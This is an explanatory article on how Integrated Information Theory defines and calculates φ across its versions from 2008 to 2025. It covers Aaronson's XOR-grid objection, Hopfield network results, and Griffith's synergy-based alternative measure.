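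In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that such results refute the claim that high Φ is sufficient for consciousness. Instead of the 2008 definition, he used his own simplified Φ, which covers only bipartitions and measures effects rather than causes. To calculate it, he randomized the inputs from one part, held those from the other part at their current values, and found the entropy of the second part's outputs. He then added the result for the opposite direction and divided the sum by the size of the smaller part to choose the cut.

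Aaronson's main example is a system that multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed Vandermonde matrix, using arithmetic modulo a large prime p. This evaluates a polynomial at n points, an operation used in the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs. Every bipartition tied after normalization, and Aaronson knew of no rule for choosing between them. He therefore kept half the matrix's rows and repeated each one, which made one bipartition the clear minimum and gave a Φ of (n/2) log₂ p bits. For large enough n, this would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. It troubled him that reducing the system's integration had given him a large, well-defined Φ.

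The 2008 paper has a rule for ties, and its definition of φ gives more sensible results here. Every element receives input from every other, so independent noise on the wires makes each part's outputs completely random, and no part's state gives any information about its past. φ therefore equals the ei of the whole, which is n log₂ p bits for the original matrix and half that for the one with repeated rows. Removing information now lowers φ, but the basic objection is stronger, because the original system has the highest φ possible for its size.

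Aaronson argues that simple gates would also have a very high Φ if they were connected as an expander graph, a network in which each gate has only a few connections but every large group of gates has many links to the rest. He offers this example in response to the possible objection that the elements above are too complicated to count as elementary.

Tononi accepted the result in a 14-page reply, which Aaronson published with his own response in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi noted that Aaronson had not used version 3.0 of the theory, on which the reply relies, but did not base his defence on this difference. In version 3.0, Φ measures how much a partition changes the whole structure of causes and effects specified by a system's mechanisms (Tononi and Koch, 2015). Tononi agreed that a large network of XOR gates could be conscious and added that the network need not be an expander, since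 a flat square grid would be enough. Aaronson estimated the grid's Φ as roughly the square root of the number of gates, which matches the growth in the 2008 paper.

Pruss (2024) points out in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that a grid of XOR gates that are all at 0 will stay at 0, yet its Φ still grows with its size. The 2008 φ also grows with the size of such a grid, because it depends on how the gates would have responded to other states.

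Tononi argued that a theory should be tested against established facts about consciousness and the brain, not common sense about grids. He cited the cerebellum, which can be removed with hardly any effect on consciousness and whose modules lack connections to each other, suggesting low integration. Aaronson replied that this evidence also depends on a judgement about what is unconscious, since the cerebellum might have an experience of its own that people cannot report. He argued that anyone who counts the cerebellum's apparent lack of consciousness as evidence for IIT should also count a grid's as evidence against the theory.

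Tononi also argued that a blank wall looks like an extended space full of locations and distances, and that creating this experience requires grid-like mechanisms. Aaronson replied that a rope also looks extended and ordered, but a line of logic gates has a small Φ that does not grow as the line gets longer.

Aaronson has the stronger argument about evidence. The 2008 paper uses the intuition that a camera is not conscious to show that consciousness requires integration. Someone who trusts that intuition needs a reason to distrust the similar intuition that a grid is not conscious. But the objection does not show that φ fails to measure integration, and a theory with strong independent support could still justify accepting that a grid is conscious.

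### Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network is a set of elements whose connection strengths store particular firing patterns. From any starting state, it tends to settle into one of these patterns, called attractors, although noise can disturb it. Balduzzi and Tononi studied a network of eight elements with six attractors: 00001111, 00110011, 01010101 and their mirror images.

In each of the network's six attractors, the first and eighth elements have opposite outputs, as do the second and seventh, the third and sixth, and the fourth and fifth. Connections within these pairs are stronger than connections between pairs. φ is lowest in the attractors because each part of the network can already rule out most previous states. It is also low in states such as 11111111, where both members of every pair have the same output even though their connections favor opposite outputs.

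φ was high in 01101001 and 10010110, which Balduzzi and Tononi call tense states. Each pair has its usual opposite outputs, but the arrangement of the pairs differs from every attractor in four of the eight elements. The state fits the network locally but not globally. More noise lowered φ and reduced the size of the main complex, in one state from all eight elements to six and in another to separate pairs.

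An ordinary Hopfield network cannot sustain a high φ because it soon settles near an attractor, where φ is about 0.3 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find a network that could. The candidates had about half of all possible connections. In an 800-step run, the best network entered 109 of its 256 possible states without settling into any of them. Its φ ranged from 0.25 to 2.9 bits and exceeded 1.1 bits 70% of the time. This shows that a small, noisy network can sustain a fairly high φ, but it does not show that networks do so without being selected for it.

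### Comparisons with the brain

Balduzzi and Tononi compare these results with several facts about consciousness. They liken the low φ of silent networks to coma and deep anaesthesia, and the low φ of fully active ones to generalized seizures. The network that alternates between high and low activity loosely resembles deep sleep, when cortical neurons switch between activity and silence about once a second. They compare the modular network to the cerebellum, and the optimized networks to the thalamocortical system, which also combines specialization and integration.

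These analogies to the brain come from small model networks. Balduzzi and Tononi acknowledge that the patterns may not hold in larger networks and that calculating φ for part of a human brain is infeasible, even with complete knowledge of its wiring. The facts about seizures, sleep and the cerebellum also helped to motivate the theory, so matching them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

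The seizure comparison depends on neurons behaving like the threshold elements in the activity experiment. The majority gates have a higher φ when all are firing than when all are silent, and the XOR grid has the same φ in every state. The cerebellum comparison also has a weakness, because each module in the modular network has a higher φ than the whole network. If the cerebellum worked the same way, the 2008 theory would imply that it contains many small consciousnesses rather than none.

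## How did later versions of the theory change the definition?

According to Griffith, later work had abandoned two of the rules explained above by 2014, the total partition and independent wire noise. For the AND triple in state 001, dropping both lowers φ from 3 bits to 1. Later versions still exclude the total partition, because they consider only cuts that separate a system into at least two parts. IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0 both put separate noise on each severed connection, so independent noise was either restored or never dropped.

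Balduzzi and Tononi also extended IIT 2.0 in *Qualia* (2009), which deals with the quality of an experience rather than its amount. Each subset of a system's connections specifies a repertoire, which they treated as a point in a space with one axis per possible state. An experience then corresponds to a shape in that space.

### IIT 3.0

In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) rebuilt the calculation from "axioms", properties they consider self-evident in every experience. Most of their changes to the 2008 definition follow from one of these axioms.

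The 2008 φ measures only the information a system's current state provides about its previous state, so an element that receives signals from the system but sends none back can still add information. Oizumi and colleagues argue that such information exists only for an outside observer, because nothing in the system depends on it. They calculate information about causes and effects separately and use the smaller value.

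They also apply the calculation to each subset of elements, which they call a mechanism, because an experience has many aspects in various combinations. For each mechanism, they find the past and future elements about which it specifies the most irreducible information. A mechanism with an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect is a "concept", and its irreducibility is φ. The whole system's Φ measures how much a cut changes the full set of concepts, and both quantities differ from the φ defined in 2008.

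A later version of the theory replaced relative entropy with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. Moving probability from 00 to 11 takes twice as much work as moving it from 00 to 01, because two elements differ instead of one. Oizumi and colleagues think this difference should matter to the system itself. Griffith objects that the result then depends on how the states are labelled, whereas relabelling doesn't change standard information measures.

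Later versions use one-way cuts, which remove the connections between two parts of a system in only one direction. To explain why, Oizumi and colleagues compare a system to a company's executive board. An employee who transcribes recordings of the board's meetings is affected by the board, but isn't an integral part of it if nothing the employee does affects the board. A set of elements therefore counts as integrated only if every part both affects the rest and is affected by it.

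Finally, IIT 3.0 no longer allows complexes to overlap. Oizumi and colleagues hold that an experience has definite borders, so among overlapping sets only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Under the 2008 definition, a gate in the AND triple could also belong to a second complex with the element that copied it. IIT 3.0 rules this out, and would exclude the copying element anyway because it sends nothing back.

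Their "minimally conscious photodiode" has a detector and a second element that stores the detector's last output and feeds it back. When exactly one of the detector's two external inputs is on, each element simply copies the other. Each therefore fixes the other's previous and next output, which would otherwise be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The distance is 0.5 for both the past and the future, so each concept has a φ of 0.5. Cutting either connection removes one element's effect and the other's cause, which destroys both concepts. Each loss counts as 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so Φ is 1. Under the 2008 definition, the same pair had a φ of 2 bits.

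### Why feedforward networks now score zero

Feedforward networks could have a positive φ under the 2008 definition, but in later versions their Φ is 0. The first layer of such a network has no causes inside the system, and the last layer has no effects there. A one-way cut on signals from the last layer back to the others changes nothing, because no such signals exist, so Φ is 0. Removing the outer layers leaves a smaller feedforward network, whose Φ is 0 for the same reason, and this can be repeated until nothing is left.

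Oizumi and colleagues accept the consequence that two systems can behave identically although only one is conscious. They built a recurrent network containing a complex with a Φ of 0.76, and a larger feedforward network that reproduces its input-output behaviour for at least four time steps but contains no complex. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether the theory is right about such a pair, and anyone who judges consciousness by what a system can do has a reason to reject the one-way cut.

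The extra steps also made the calculation slower. Oizumi and colleagues put its practical limit at about a dozen elements. In 2016 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed a hybrid of versions 2.0 and 3.0 in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*. The paper classifies possible measures by how they divide a system, which distributions they compare and how they compare them.

### IIT 4.0

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the next version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which appeared in a journal in 2023. They returned to the 2008 order, first using a quantity called φₛ to find complexes from the integration of the whole system, then analysing the subsets inside. The amount of consciousness is a separate quantity, Φ, the sum of the integrated information of all the causal distinctions within a complex and of the relations between them.

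The largest change is that the calculation no longer compares whole distributions. Albantakis and colleagues hold that every experience is specific, so a system must select one cause state and one effect state. It selects those with the highest intrinsic information. For a current state s and a possible next state s̄, this is

iiₑ(s, s̄) = p(s̄ | s) × log₂[ p(s̄ | s) / p(s̄) ]

Here p(s̄) is the average probability of s̄ over all possible current states. The logarithm measures how much the current state raises the chance of s̄, and the factor in front measures how far the system concentrates on that one state. If a system fixes the next output of one element, its intrinsic information is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. Adding an element that fires at random leaves the relative entropy at 1 bit but lowers the intrinsic information to 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5. Albantakis and colleagues measure intrinsic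 information in "ibits" to distinguish it from relative entropy.

To find φₛ, they replace the severed connections with independent noise and see how much less likely the transition becomes. If p^θ is the probability after a cut θ, the two sides are

φₑ = p(sₑ′ | s) × log₂[ p(sₑ′ | s) / p^θ(sₑ′ | s) ]

φ_c = p(s_c′ | s) × log₂[ p(s | s_c′) / p^θ(s | s_c′) ]

where s_c′ and sₑ′ are the selected cause and effect. The smaller of the two counts, on the principle that nothing exists more than the least it exists.

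As in 2008, the search for the minimum partition compares normalized values but reports an un-normalized one. The divisor is now the largest number of connections the partition could cut. Albantakis and colleagues chose it so that the search finds the weak connections between two large groups instead of cutting off single elements. They also reversed the rule for ties, which now selects the partition with the largest un-normalized value.

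Applying these formulas to the three AND gates shows how much has changed:

| State | 2008 φ | IIT 4.0 φₛ |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 bit | 0 ibits |
| 001 | 3 bits | 0 ibits |
| 111 | 1 bit | 6 ibits |

The network goes from 001 to 000, and would do so even if the third gate sent noise, because each of the other two gates has another input that is silent. The third gate's signals don't affect the next state, so φₛ is 0. In 111, every gate needs both inputs, and each severed connection halves the chance of staying in 111. Every partition therefore loses exactly 1 ibit per severed connection, so they all tie. The new rule picks the partition that cuts all six connections, which gives 6 ibits. The 2008 rule for ties would give 2 ibits.

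The result, 6 ibits, is twice the whole system's intrinsic information of 3 ibits. In the 2008 definition, the total partition prevented integrated information from exceeding the information of the whole system. Griffith (2026) points out in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* that IIT 4.0 has no such limit.

Albantakis and colleagues conclude that typical computers have the wrong physical architecture for consciousness. On their account, a computer running a superintelligent program would experience nothing or nearly nothing, even if its behaviour were indistinguishable from a person's.

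### The 2025 revision

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, kept most of IIT 4.0 but added a requirement that a system provide its own alternatives. Their example is a single element that always repeats its last output. An experimenter can set it to 0 or 1 and see that it copies, but if left alone in state 1, it can only stay in state 1. Mayner and colleagues argue that the element cannot make a difference to itself because, from its own perspective, there is only one option.

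They measure the available alternatives by intrinsic differentiation, the negative logarithm of the probability of the selected state:

i_diff = −log₂ p(s′ | s)

The old intrinsic information, now called intrinsic specification (i_spec), measures how strongly the system specifies that state. The system's new intrinsic information, ii, is the smallest of these two quantities on both the cause side and the effect side. Integrated information cannot exceed it:

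φₛ = min{ φ_c, φₑ, ii }

In a deterministic system, the next state has a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so φₛ is 0 however the system's elements are connected. This result comes from the effect side, because a state of a deterministic system may have several possible causes but only one possible effect. The AND gates now have a φₛ of 0 in every state, as do the 2008 paper's other deterministic networks and the photodiode of IIT 3.0.

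Complete randomness also gives 0, because the system specifies nothing. For a single element that repeats its output with probability p, φₛ peaks at 0.427 ibits when p = 0.744. Mayner and colleagues also varied the determinism of a six-element network from the IIT 4.0 paper. Its φₛ was highest at an intermediate level of determinism, and at low levels the network split into two-element complexes.

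The new formula also keeps φₛ low, even for large systems. If a system of n binary elements selects an effect state with probability p, its differentiation is −log₂ p and its specification is at most n × p. φₛ cannot exceed the smaller of the two, which is largest when they are equal, at about 16 ibits for a million elements. The 2008 definition gave a million XOR gates in a square grid a φ of 1,000 bits. A perfectly reliable grid now scores 0, so Aaronson's objection no longer applies to it. The objection could still apply to a slightly noisy grid, since any complex counts as conscious and φₛ does not measure how conscious it is.

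Griffith sees no clear theoretical reason to deny consciousness to deterministic systems. The earlier versions also counted alternatives that never occur for a reason, because Balduzzi and Tononi imposed them to distinguish a working mechanism from a replay. Mayner and colleagues now attribute those alternatives to the experimenter rather than the system. They add that large-scale units such as groups of neurons can be unpredictable because of outside fluctuations or unknown internal details, so brains could still score above 0.

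### Four networks, four versions

Griffith compared the versions on two-element networks, where there is little doubt about where to cut. The values are averages over the states each network can enter, and for versions from 2014 onward they cover only the cause side. The last column shows Griffith's own measure, explained below.

| Network | 2008 | 2014 | 2023 | 2025 | Synergy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
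| GET-GET | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR-ZERO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| AND-AND | 0.19 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| AND-OR | 0.88 | 1.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

GET-GET is the couple described earlier, in which each element copies the other. Every version before 2025 gives it a high value.

In XOR-ZERO, the first element fires if exactly one of the two elements fired at the previous step, and the second never fires. The first element therefore can't affect the second, so the system's integrated information falls from 1 to 0 in later versions of the theory, which use one-way cuts.

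When both gates in AND-AND, a pair of AND gates, are firing, φ is 0 under the 2008 definition. In IIT 4.0 it is 2 ibits, because cutting the connections between the gates lowers the probability that both fire from 1 to 1/4. Duplicating an AND gate lowered φ under the 2008 definition, but in IIT 4.0 it raises average φ from 0 to 0.50.

AND-OR has one AND gate and one OR gate, each taking both gates' previous outputs as input. Its value under the 2023 definition is 0 because usually at least one gate's output doesn't depend on its partner's signal. An AND gate whose own previous output was 0 will output 0 whatever its partner did, and an OR gate whose own previous output was 1 will output 1. In the state where only the OR gate outputs 1, two possible causes tie. Choosing the other one would raise the cause-side average to 0.5, but the value with effects included is 0 either way.

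The 2008 column leaves out the total partition. Including it would raise the value for AND-AND, as noted earlier, and lower the value for AND-OR to 0.79. The 2014 values need more caution, because Griffith's appendix also gives values for that version with causes and effects combined, and these don't fit the definition of Φ in Oizumi and colleagues' paper. The appendix gives 0 for GET-GET, although mutual copying gives the photodiode a Φ of 1 in that paper, and 0.5 for XOR-ZERO, although a one-way system must score 0.

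### Is copying integration?

Griffith thinks GET-GET should not score so highly on a measure of integration, because no part of it combines information. He argues that two identical brain hemispheres that did nothing but copy their states back and forth would not share a single experience. The same pattern appears in larger networks on the cause side of IIT 4.0, where a ring of three copying elements scores 2 in every state, while a fully connected network whose elements fire at thresholds of one, two and three inputs always scores 0.

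His alternative relies on synergy, the information that several sources provide together but not individually. He calculates it by subtracting the sources' "union" information from the mutual information between all the sources and a target. The union information is the smallest total compatible with the information each source provides about the target on its own. Neither input to an XOR gate gives any information about the output on its own, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. In GET-GET, each element's past determines one element's present, and these two separate bits make up all the mutual information, so the synergy is 0.

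Griffith offers four measures based on this idea. The one in the table follows IIT 4.0 most closely, replacing mutual information with the same kind of intrinsic information about one state. He also keeps the present state whole instead of partitioning it. When he calculated this measure for both past and future and took the smaller value, every example network scored 0. A second measure adds up all the synergy across past and future. A third treats each part's past and future as one source and gives more varied results, though it ranks one simpler three-element network above the more diverse one. The fourth, the strictest, is 0 for all deterministic systems.

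The argument for the older approach is that it was meant to determine whether a system is one thing or several. In GET-GET, each element depends completely on the other, and neither specifies anything once they are separated. The system therefore cannot be reduced to its spatial parts, even though its information can be divided into two streams that each cross the cut. Griffith grants that there is nothing conceptually wrong with this view, and Albantakis and colleagues state that irreducibility as they define it differs from synergy. They also note that a ring of one-way connections can be highly integrated and still have a very sparse causal structure. In IIT 4.0, a high φₛ for copying therefore does not necessarily imply much consciousness.

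XOR-ZERO has 1 bit of synergy. If the element that never fires instead copies the XOR gate's previous output, the synergy falls to 0, even though the two elements now affect each other. This happens because the network's state now reveals each element's past separately, leaving no further information about the two together. Synergy therefore seems a better measure of how a system combines information than of whether its parts form a single system, which was Balduzzi and Tononi's question in 2008.
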